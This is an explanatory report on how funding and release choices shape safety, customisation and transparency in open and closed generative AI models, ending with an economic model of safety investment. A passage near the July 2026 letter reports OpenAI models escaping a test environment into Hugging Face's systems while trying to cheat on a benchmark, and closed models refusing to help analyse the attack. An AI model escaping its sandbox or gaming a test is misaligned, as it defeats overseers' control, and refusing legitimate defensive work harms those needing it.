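# How funding models shape safety, customisation and transparency in open and closed generative AI

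## What are open and closed models, and what are their safety layers?

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Nearly all of its abilities come from its weights, the numbers that its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. These models are called closed. Others, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Money for either kind may come from subscriptions, advertising, chip sales, grants or other sources. Funding source and type of release don't always go together, so it helps to look at release separately first.

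### The range of release

Open and closed are the two ends of a range. Irene Solaiman set out a gradient of access in 2023, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) drew on it to call the choice between open-source and closed-source release "a false dichotomy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, divides the range into seven steps. The table uses these steps and most of the report's examples. The example for the last step, OLMo, comes from *Open Language Models* (2026), a Harvard guest lecture by Lambert, who helped to build OLMo.

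| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through an app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also train the hosted model further on their own data | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
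| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence's limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without use restrictions | OLMo (Ai2) |

An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model, usually for a fee per token (a short piece of text). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change its behaviour or skills. People usually call the models in the first four rows closed. From the fifth row on, the weights are available outside the developer's computers, so the developer loses most of its control over the model. In the rows below that, outsiders also learn how the developer made the model.

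A developer can also make a model more open over time, as the Chinese company Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and finally it released the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this release. Z.AI wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

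### Why "open-weight" and "open-source" differ

The term "open source" has a settled meaning in software, but companies and journalists often apply it to any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) sets ten conditions. Anyone may sell or give away the program as part of a larger package (1). The source code must be available in the form a programmer would use to change it (2). The licence must allow modified versions (3), though it may require them to carry a different name (4), and it may not exclude any person or group (5) or any field of use (6). The last four conditions prevent indirect restrictions. The rights must pass to everyone who receives a copy (7) and must not depend on the program being part of a particular product (8). The licence must not restrict other software shipped with the program (9) or depend on a particular technology (10).

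The condition about source code is awkward for AI because nobody writes a language model's weights by hand or can read them as code. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative therefore published a separate Open Source AI Definition, which sets out what a person needs to modify a machine-learning system. It begins with four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The organisation still had version 1.0 on its website when it published the conference report *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December 2026.

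Providing "data information" requires less than releasing all the data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer must share whatever data it can lawfully pass on and say where to find data that is public or for sale. It may withhold material such as patient records if it describes it in detail. Critics think this is too lenient, because nobody can fully reproduce a model or check its security without all of its data. The organisation replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and keep it out of fields like medicine. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) avoids the dispute by giving the two standards separate names. Either standard lets outsiders rebuild something close to the original model, and the term "fully open" covers both.

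Few prominent models meet even the more lenient standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information. Confusingly, Mozilla printed the ten software conditions next to this result, although they include nothing about training data. The data requirement comes from the 2024 definition.

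Finding none among sixteen also doesn't mean that none exist. Volunteers who tested the Open Source Initiative's AI definition before its release passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. The Initiative treats these results as a learning exercise and does not certify models. Mozilla's own introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code.

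A permissive licence does not make up for missing data. Half of the ten most-used models in the first edition of Mozilla's report have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), but the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. By contrast, BLOOM's makers released its data and code, and it would probably meet the definition if they changed its licence. Nvidia has released much of the training data for its Nemotron models but, according to Lambert, not all of it.

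### The safety layers

A safety layer is any measure that limits harmful output or use. Developers stack several of them because each one fails some of the time. They run roughly from the earliest stage of development to the point of access:

1. Filtering of training data. The developer removes material that would teach dangerous skills. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the document that accompanied two open-weight models, describes filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular. Makers of image models can leave out nude pictures, so that the model is less useful for faking intimate images of real people. Filtering is costly and makes errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

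2. Refusal training. The developer trains the model, largely on examples and human ratings, to decline harmful requests. Users look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the refusal, and a single crowdsourced project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

3. Filters on requests and answers. Separate software screens what the user sends and what the model writes back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective against both accidents and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them.

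4. Account monitoring. The host watches for signs of malicious use and can cut off the people responsible. Someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions is hard to catch, and enforcement sometimes hits safety researchers instead.

5. Usage policy. This is a list of forbidden uses. It stops nothing by itself, but it gives a host grounds for closing an account and may give a developer a legal claim. It also sits badly with open source, because the software definition forbids a licence to exclude any field of use. Lambert accordingly does not count licences with such policies as open-source, and he notes that the courts have tested little of this.

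6. Restricted access. The developer decides who may use the model at all, through identity checks, approval of particular users or a refusal to release. Anthropic declined to offer its Mythos model to the public for fear that attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws, as RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by a firm of industry analysts, recounts.

Data filtering and refusal training are built-in safeguards. They shape the model's weights, so their effects are included in every copy. Request and answer filters are system guardrails, which run outside the model on the host's computers. Monitoring also requires a host who can see what users do.

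### One request by two routes

Suppose a company offers the same model through its own service and as a download, and someone asks each version for help growing a dangerous virus.

On the service, the person needs an account, and the company may ask for proof of identity before it unlocks the riskiest functions. A filter then screens the request and may block it before it reaches the model. If clever wording gets the request through, the model will probably refuse it. If a jailbreak defeats the refusal as well, the model may still be unable to help much, because the company kept the relevant material out of its training data. A second filter checks the model's output. The company can log all of this and, after a few such attempts, close the account under its usage policy.

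The person with the downloaded copy runs it at home, with no account and no connection to the company. Data filtering still works because the model never learned the missing information, but Tse and colleagues point out that the user can supply it from another source. Refusal training also still works until somebody fine-tunes it away. There are no filters unless the user installs them. The usage policy still forbids the request, but the company will never learn of it. Restricted access no longer applies because the weights are public.

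When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that it would be unable to add protections later or "to revoke access", and that businesses might have to build their own versions of the safeguards around its hosted models.

As a middle route, an inference provider (a company that runs models and sells access to them) can host the same open weights behind its own filters and accounts. This can restore most of the missing layers, but the provider decides how strict they are, rather than the model's developer.

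### Customisation, transparency and deployment control

Customisation is how far users can adapt a model to their own needs. On a closed service, they can write standing instructions and sometimes fine-tune the model through the API, on the developer's machines and under its rules. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning through an API can override a model's safeguards. Users who have the weights can fine-tune on private data without asking anyone, for instance to suit a minority language or to draft legal documents. If they also have the training data and code, they can revisit decisions the developer made before the weights existed. Without those materials, the Open Source Initiative says, upstream decisions "become the defaults downstream". A licence may still forbid uses that the files make possible.

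Transparency covers what a developer discloses about how it made and tested a model, and how far outsiders can check it. Public weights help outsiders check a model, since some research into its inner workings is impossible without them, but they reveal much less about how it was made. OpenAI's gpt-oss card gives the number of layers and the 2.1 million hours of chip time used to train the larger model, but its paragraph on the pretraining data is only three sentences long. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024) found that, across 40 language models from 2019 to 2023, weights and the code for running them were open about as often as closed, while training data and safety evaluations leaned heavily towards closed. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic comparison last updated in August 2026, lists the Swiss model Apertus and OLMo near the top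 and Llama 3 and Qwen near the bottom, although people can download all four. The index gives little credit for weights alone, which it describes as "the most inscrutable component".

Deployment control is the power to change, monitor, limit or withdraw a model after release. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once, but it can just as easily alter or remove, without warning, a model that customers have built products on. No one has this control over every copy of an open-weight model, because each holder controls their own. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take a file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. A developer therefore cannot reverse an open release, though it can still open a closed model later.

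### Funding and release are separate choices

Many open-weight models come from companies that want to make a profit. According to RedMonk, Nvidia gives models away to sell more chips, and IBM does so to sell consulting and software. RedMonk counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some way. Companies also switch between open and closed releases while remaining businesses. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and released it nine months later, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and published gpt-oss in 2025. Meta followed its open-weight Llama models with Muse Spark, which was closed when it launched in spring 2026. By October, Lambert listed a "Muse Spark Open" among models with downloadable weights.

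A non-profit has no shareholders to gain from its model, but it could still keep the model closed. It might pay for a medical model with grants and offer it only through its own website, perhaps to protect patients' records or because it thought the weights too dangerous to publish.

A subscription chatbot and a grant-funded, fully open model differ in both funding and openness, so either could explain a gap in safety between them. Gpt-oss and the models behind ChatGPT make a better comparison, although they also differ in capability, because OpenAI funds both from the same income. Only the hosted models come with OpenAI's filters and account checks, because OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss.

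## How do developers of open and closed models make money?

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret is the only source of that model, so it can charge more than the model costs to run and spend the difference on training the next one. If it publishes the weights, any company with enough chips can sell the same model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. How much the developer loses depends on what its customers were paying for.

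### Selling access

A company that relies on API fees has the most to lose from releasing its model's weights, because a rival host could use them to sell the same service to its customers. In *What comes next with open models*, a March 2026 article in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert said that releasing the weights behind a hosted API would be "business suicide".

Subscription revenue suffers less when a developer releases a model openly, because subscribers also pay for an app that works without any setup. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.AI sell coding plans for models that anyone can download, and Lambert reports very high demand for them. He expects most people to pay for a cheap interface rather than work out how to run the model themselves, at least where the seller charges per person. A business that buys billions of tokens has more reason to compare sellers.

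Enterprise contracts bundle the model with support, reliable service and help with compliance. Open weights can help a supplier win such a contract, because the customer knows it could move the model elsewhere if the supplier raised its prices. But open weights also let other firms compete for the support work. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports that Frank Nagle, a researcher at MIT, compares these firms to Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux.

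So far the market for such services is fairly small. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that in July 2026, 6.1% of its customers that pay for AI were paying a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026). In a survey that Mozilla commissioned, 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla blames a lack of tools and support more than the quality of the models. If that is right, the developer of a model or another company can earn money by providing those tools and support.

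Closed access can bring in billions of dollars. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to the company's filing, as reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

Investors' money lets a developer put off earning an income. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it. For a young company without a sales force, releasing an open model can help to attract investors. One good open model quickly wins users and attention, and Lambert remarks that many AI companies have raised a great deal of money on less. The company loses no current sales by giving the model away, but it will struggle later, when investors want a return and its best asset is already free.

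### Paying for models out of another business

Some developers don't need their models to earn money directly. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta made $50.08 billion of its $51.24 billion in revenue (about 98%) from advertising, according to PPC Land (2025). Meta uses AI to choose which posts and adverts people see, and *Meta postQ* (Sharma and Kyal, 2026) credits it with improving engagement and ad targeting. Letting people download Meta's language models doesn't reduce that income, because the adverts are on Facebook and Instagram. If Meta relied on adverts inside a chatbot instead, it could lose income, because people could run the same model at home without them.

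Cloud companies rent out the computers that models run on. They can host a popular open model without training it themselves, and often without paying its developer. A cloud company that also sells its own closed model risks losing some of those sales to the open one.

Google's earlier strategy helps explain what companies in this position choose to release. Google gave away the Android operating system and the Chrome browser, and even paid phone makers to use Android. In 2011 the investor Bill Gurley, whom Lambert quotes, described both products as moats around Google's search business. Google wanted every layer between itself and the consumer to be free, so that no other company could charge for it or block Google's access to consumers. It kept its search and advertising code closed. A company that follows this logic releases whatever supports its main product and keeps the product itself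 closed.

### Nvidia and the logic of complements

Economists call two products complements if one sells better when the other is cheap, as with printers and ink. Nvidia sells chips, which are of little use for AI without models, so it gains when good models are free.

Wing's *Kimi* (2026), a note from a venture capital firm, roughly estimates that developers of closed models keep more than 80 cents of each dollar of API income, while companies that host open models keep only 40 to 45 cents. The rest goes towards chips, electricity and other running costs. If customers spend the same total amount, a switch to open models therefore moves money from the owners of models to the suppliers of hardware.

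But customers may not spend the same amount. Open models are cheaper, so Nvidia gains only if people use many more tokens. Closed developers also spend much of their margin on training, which requires chips too. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Nvidia therefore benefits from both kinds of model. A safer claim is that open models give it more customers and make it less dependent on a few. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to reduce their reliance on its chips, partly by building their own.

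Nvidia also learns from making models. In an interview with Interconnects, its researcher Bryan Catanzaro said the Nemotron models serve both research into computer systems and the wider community of developers. Lambert considers Nvidia the only company with an obvious and strong financial reason to be open. Nvidia risks annoying its best customers, however, because a Nemotron model good enough to replace Claude or GPT would compete with the companies that buy the most chips.

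### Borrowing other companies' hardware

Chinese developers have the opposite problem from Nvidia: a successful model can attract more users than they can serve, because US export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022. In July 2026, three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to publish the weights within days.

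Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argues that releasing K3's weights lets Moonshot reach users it would otherwise have turned away, because American and other cloud companies can run the model on chips that Moonshot could not buy. Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and API access.

Chan's argument explains why a developer short of chips wants help from other companies, but it doesn't fully explain why the developer would publish the weights. Moonshot could have licensed K3 privately to a few cloud companies for a fee, as closed developers do to reach customers through other firms' data centres. With a public release, nobody has to negotiate first, and customers wary of a Chinese supplier can run the model on machines they control. Chan himself says chip limits make the strategy more attractive but don't fully account for it. Meta, which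 has no such shortage, has also released weights.

Moonshot then tried to recover some of the income through the K3 licence, which requires large hosts to reach a separate agreement with the company. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of revenue in some of these deals. Alibaba was preparing similar terms for its next large Qwen model.

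### Many users, little income

According to Mozilla figures from mid-2026, reported by the Open Source Initiative, open models accounted for 20% of use, measured in tokens, and 4% of revenue. In its own announcement, Mozilla gave the same share of revenue but said open models had "roughly a third" of use. The 20% figure closely matches a study by Nagle and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who followed traffic from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The figure probably comes from that study, in which case these 2026 figures describe the market of a year earlier.

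Price differences account for nearly all of the gap between open models' share of use and their share of revenue. Nagle and Yue found an average price of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones. If users bought 80 million tokens from closed models and 20 million from open ones, they would pay $148.80 and $4.60 respectively. Open models would then have 20% of the use and 3% of the revenue, close to the measured 4%.

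At these average prices, a user who switches from a closed to an open model saves $1.63 per million tokens and pays 23 cents. The 23 cents go first to the host, which runs the model. By Wing's estimate of margins, the host spends about 13 cents on chips, electricity and other running costs and keeps about 10. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter charges roughly 5%, or about one cent. The model's developer receives nothing unless it is also the host or has a deal like Moonshot's, which would bring it about 7 cents at the full 30%. These numbers come from different years and sources, so they show only the rough proportions.

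Open developers have lost less than the full $1.63, because many people who will pay 23 cents for a task would leave it undone at $1.86. Open models in the study also scored about 90% as well as closed ones, so customers were not always buying the same thing. Nagle and Yue still calculate that better choices of model could save users worldwide about $25 billion a year, before the cost of switching.

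Newer data show open developers starting to earn more. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter and publishes monthly figures.

| Month (2026) | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) attributes almost all of the jump in spending to Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.2. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these two models as for DeepSeek's, and used them for demanding work that had previously gone to closed models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models reached a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August. That month DeepSeek more than doubled its output price, which Mozilla records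 as the first rise in an open model's list price. An open model can evidently command a good price if it is strong enough, even though others may host it.

Neither gateway represents the whole market. OpenRouter handles about 1% of world spending on running models, and Nagle notes that it attracts people who like to switch. Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI as open, and it values every request at the developer's list price, regardless of what the customer paid. Both sets of figures leave out chatbot subscriptions and the open models that companies run on their own machines, so open models' true share of use may be higher and their share of income even lower.

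Developers may hope that an open release will make them money later. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure this. In their economic model, the owner of an AI model decides how open to make it, and other developers then choose which model to build on according to quality, openness and price. After fitting their economic model to data from Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu found that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the remaining benefits to what the owner learns from studying how outsiders adapt the model, which improves the next version and attracts more users.

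But they inferred those later gains rather than observing them. They assumed that owners choose the level of openness that serves them best in the long run, and calculated how large the future benefit must be to justify that choice. The calculation would therefore treat a company that released its model out of principle or misjudgement as one that expected a large future profit. Lambert thinks that principle and hope were common motives, and that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models.

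### Meta changes its mind twice

Meta is a useful test case because its release policy changed while its main source of income did not. It began releasing its Llama models in 2023. According to Jamison and Yu, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said his main aim was to expand market share and build an ecosystem around the company.

On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from a new research unit on which it had spent billions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta did not release the weights. People could use the model on Meta's website and app, and a few selected customers could try an API (The Decoder, *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*). Meta later sold access to its models through its own API.

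Meta changed its policy again in August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model meant to run on people's own devices, and promised to release the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Zuckerberg published a long essay at the same time that set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta released the larger model in mid-October as Muse Spark Open, a few days after introducing Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called Muse Spark Open the strongest open model from an American company "by quite some margin", although it still trailed the best Chinese ones.

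Advertising paid for all of this. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, 26% higher than a year before. Ad revenue, the number of adverts shown and the price of each had all risen, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026). Meta's business stayed the same, so it cannot by itself explain why the company closed its leading model in April and opened a version of it in October. Google also relies largely on advertising, but it has kept its best models closed throughout and released a smaller open family, Gemma.

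Advertising helps explain how Meta could afford both to give models away and to sell them cheaply in 2026. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below comparable models while Zuckerberg complained of his rivals' "very high margins". A company that depended on API fees would have found either move much harder.

The timing probably has more to do with Meta's competitive position. By October it had a better model to sell, so it gave up less by releasing the older one. It also had an opening in the market, because Chinese developers had built more than twenty open models better than the best Western ones, and Lambert observes that users adopt Western models far more readily when performance is equal. Neither explanation is complete, since Meta released its best models in the Llama years and only later began keeping its strongest one closed.

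Meta also kept some ways to earn money from Muse Spark Open. Large companies that deploy it need a separate licence, and Meta's own API still competes with theirs.

### Who signed the July 2026 letter

If income shapes companies' views on open weights, it should affect what they ask of governments. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, but Anthropic did not.

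Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggested that "how a company makes money can help predict its position" on open-weight AI. Hardware sellers want as many models as possible, while closed-model sellers have revenue from their models to protect. Five companies show how well this prediction works.

| Company | Main source of income | Position one would expect | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
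| Nvidia | Chips | In favour | Yes |
| Replit | Software built on other companies' models | In favour | Yes |
| Google | Advertising, with closed models as a further business | Divided | Yes |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Against | Yes |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Against | No |

The prediction holds for Nvidia and for Replit, whose head of AI told Forlini that he would welcome the pressure on prices. It fails for OpenAI, which makes money in much the same way as Anthropic and was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Anthropic was left alone defending a business model that all three big closed developers still depend on.

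Part of the answer is that signing committed the companies to very little. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared research tools and avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but none of them promises to release anything. OpenAI could sign and still keep its best models closed. At least one of its senior employees, head of strategic futures Dean Ball, was plainly unenthusiastic about open weights, writing the same month that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism".

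Forlini offers another motive. OpenAI may have feared that a government able to ban Chinese models would next decide which American models could be sold. That is plausible, but Anthropic had even more reason to worry, because in June the administration had effectively forced its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market. Anthropic still refused to sign, so something other than revenue or fear of regulation must explain why the two companies acted differently.

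Anthropic's own explanation is about safety. In a reply published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but worried about powerful ones because outsiders can run them without safeguards or monitoring and the developer cannot take them back. He rejected the letter's suggestion that wide access would necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from easily bought materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones, and said the results should settle how risky open weights are.

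The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but they disagree about the balance of risks. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find weaknesses first, and that dependence on a few closed systems creates its own dangers.

An incident that month gave them a good example. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack, they refused on security grounds, so the company used open models on its own machines. The case shows that a system guardrail can hinder a defender. It has little bearing on Amodei's main worry, biology, where a defender cannot fix the problem with a software update.

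The policies Anthropic supports for safety reasons also suit its business. It sells closed models, and it supports limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). Both measures would slow its Chinese competitors. But Amodei opposed a US ban on Chinese open models, even though a ban would have protected Anthropic from cheap competition more directly. He argued that stopping American businesses from using the models would do nothing about misuse, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His opposition is some evidence that his stated reasons are sincere, though it doesn't show how he would weigh them if they cost the company a great deal.

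On the Monday after the letter, Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which campaigns for open research and for rules that treat open models as "defensive assets". Its founding members include SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies. The alliance does not oppose closed models. Nvidia wrote that the world needs both, which is unsurprising because it sells chips to the makers of both.

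### Will open developers have to pool their money?

Lambert doubts that the present mixture of subsidies and investors' money can last. He argued in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, April 2026) that the cost of training a competitive model was rising from millions of dollars to billions. As models improve, a company loses more potential revenue by giving its best one away. He expected many companies to keep releasing small models that work alongside closed ones, but fewer and fewer to release models near the frontier.

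Businesses that rely on open models would then have to secure their own supply. Few could pay for a whole training run, but many might pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough of them joined. In return they could get early access to the model and influence decisions such as its size. Lambert says his first instinct is that such a consortium would fail, because training a good model requires a single team with a clear aim and a consortium would have to please everyone. He still thinks economic pressure will produce one.

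The closest thing to a consortium for open models so far is the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA launched in March with eight other companies, including Mistral AI, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines (NVIDIA, 2026). The companies plan to develop an open model together on NVIDIA's cloud computers. Lambert sees the coalition as one rich company's attempt to start a consortium with its own money. NVIDIA could lose interest if its models upset its customers, if competition cut into its chip profits, or if the models became so good that it preferred to keep them to itself.

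Events since April have not followed his forecast very closely. Brand and Lambert (2026) reported in *Latest open artifacts (#22)* that by June the number and variety of organisations releasing open models were growing, whereas a year earlier a handful of mostly Chinese companies had dominated. Thinking Machines released its first model in July. In October Reflection introduced its first model and Mistral announced a large one, with the weights to follow. All three companies trained their own models despite belonging to Nvidia's coalition.

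Lambert predicted plenty of smaller open models, so a longer list of developers is consistent with his view. Kimi K3 fits his predictions less well. In March he thought the gap between open and closed models was more likely to grow than shrink, but by Wing's account, K3 came within three points of the best closed model on a widely used index in July. Its developer, Moonshot, is the kind of start-up he expected to run short of money first, but it found a way to charge the companies that host its models instead of sharing its costs with them.

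It is too early to say whether such fees can pay for models that cost billions. Lambert noted in October that neither Moonshot nor Z.AI had released a successor to its summer model. Reflection and Mistral still depend on investors, and Meta depends on advertising, which paid for its closed model in April and its open models in October.

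## Does revenue make closed services safer?

Revenue could make a closed service safer because it can pay for safety work, and because customers who suffer from a model's mistakes can refuse to pay as much for it. But a company can also raise its revenue by telling people what they want to hear, or by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out mathematically when seeking profit leads companies to invest in safety. Recent decisions by OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic give some idea of how far the theory applies.

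### A theory of safety and profit

Tsoy, a researcher at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, imagines one provider selling a language model to several businesses that compete with each other. His example is travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves them work, but it may give someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses customers or has to pay a fine. The provider and the agencies each try to maximise their own profit, and they act in a fixed order:

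1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do on its own version.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and demand sets the price.

An agency's cost for one unit of its product, such as a booking, is:

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety data, meaning examples that teach the language model to avoid accidents. The cost that would remain after perfect training is a, the extra cost of accidents that training could prevent is b, and β sets how quickly more data prevents them. Suppose that a and b are both 0.2 and β is 0.5. The cost is then 0.4 with one unit of safety data, 0.3 with four units, 0.25 with 16 and 0.22 with 100, so early examples reduce the cost much more than later ones.

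The data can come from an agency or the provider. If the agency supplies k examples and the provider supplies p, then n = k + p^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The provider's data count for less because they are less relevant to travel. If ρ is 0.5, 100 of the provider's examples count as much as ten of the agency's. But unlike an agency's own examples, the provider's help every agency.

In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents. The provider still has a reason to prevent them, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and lets the provider bargain for a higher fee.

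### Why competing businesses may overspend

Take two agencies in a market of size 1. Tsoy measures how easily customers can substitute one agency's product for the other's on a scale from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.5. To keep things simple, count the fee as part of each agency's costs, hold it constant and assume that it just covers the provider's running costs. Each agency then sells this quantity:

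q = (1.5 − 2 × own cost + 0.5 × rival's cost) / 3.75

Its profit, before it pays for any safety work, is q squared.

| Costs | First agency's profit | Second agency's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.4 | 0.0576 | 0.0576 | 0.1152 |
| First 0.3, second 0.4 | 0.0860 | 0.0514 | 0.1374 |
| Both 0.3 | 0.0784 | 0.0784 | 0.1568 |

An agency that cuts its cost from 0.4 to 0.3 through safety work gains 0.0284 before paying for that work. Its rival loses 0.0062 because some customers switch, so their combined gain is 0.0222. If the work costs 0.025, the first agency will still pay for it, although this reduces their combined profit. The second agency will then do the same, because catching up is worth 0.0270 to it. After paying for the work, each earns 0.0534, less than the 0.0576 each would have earned if neither had done it.

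The agencies spend more on safety than is best for their own profits, but their customers pay 0.58 instead of 0.64 and gain more than the agencies lose. Under Tsoy's general formulas, with β still at 0.5, two agencies in this example collect about 21% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit, but about 17% less than would be best for businesses and consumers together. Competition can also push safety spending past that higher level, but at this degree of similarity it would take at least eight agencies. The higher level still excludes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Including it would usually justify more safety work, provided that training can prevent most of the accidents.

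However, more competition can also reduce safety. Each additional rival reduces an agency's sales, so the agency gains less in total from a saving on each sale and spends less on safety.

### Why the provider may underspend

The provider pays for safety training before it bargains over fees, and it recovers only part of the benefit through those fees. The agencies might all be better off if they paid the provider to do more safety training, but each bargains alone, and Tsoy finds that this extra payment doesn't arise naturally.

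The shortfall can be large. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay a flat fee on top of running costs, and ρ is 0.5. If the agencies also do some training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The agencies make up the difference, so the chatbots end up just as safe, but each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. The public gets a less safe product when the agencies rely entirely on the provider for safety training.

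Two closed services with identical customers could also differ in safety because of how they charge. A fee per token makes each extra use more expensive, so agencies use the service less. A flat fee avoids this effect and gives the provider more profit and more reason to invest in safety. Tsoy has business contracts in mind, though, so this doesn't mean that a $20 chatbot subscription is safer than an API.

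### What the theory leaves out

Tsoy considers ordinary errors, such as toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, which become less common as training data increases. He excludes catastrophic risks. A business might pay more for a chatbot that insults fewer customers, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger using the same model to make a virus.

The basic version also has only one provider. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that several providers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety if switching between them were difficult. If switching were easy, competition would eliminate the profit they need to recover that investment. An open-weight model also lowers the closed provider's fees by giving businesses an alternative. A business that moves to the open-weight model generally ends up with less safety data in total, because it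 no longer benefits from the closed provider's training.

Making the provider liable for accidents does not always lead to more safety work. If a regulator only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody's safety spending changes. Adding new liability increases safety work if training can prevent the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the whole business less profitable, which gives everyone less reason to invest.

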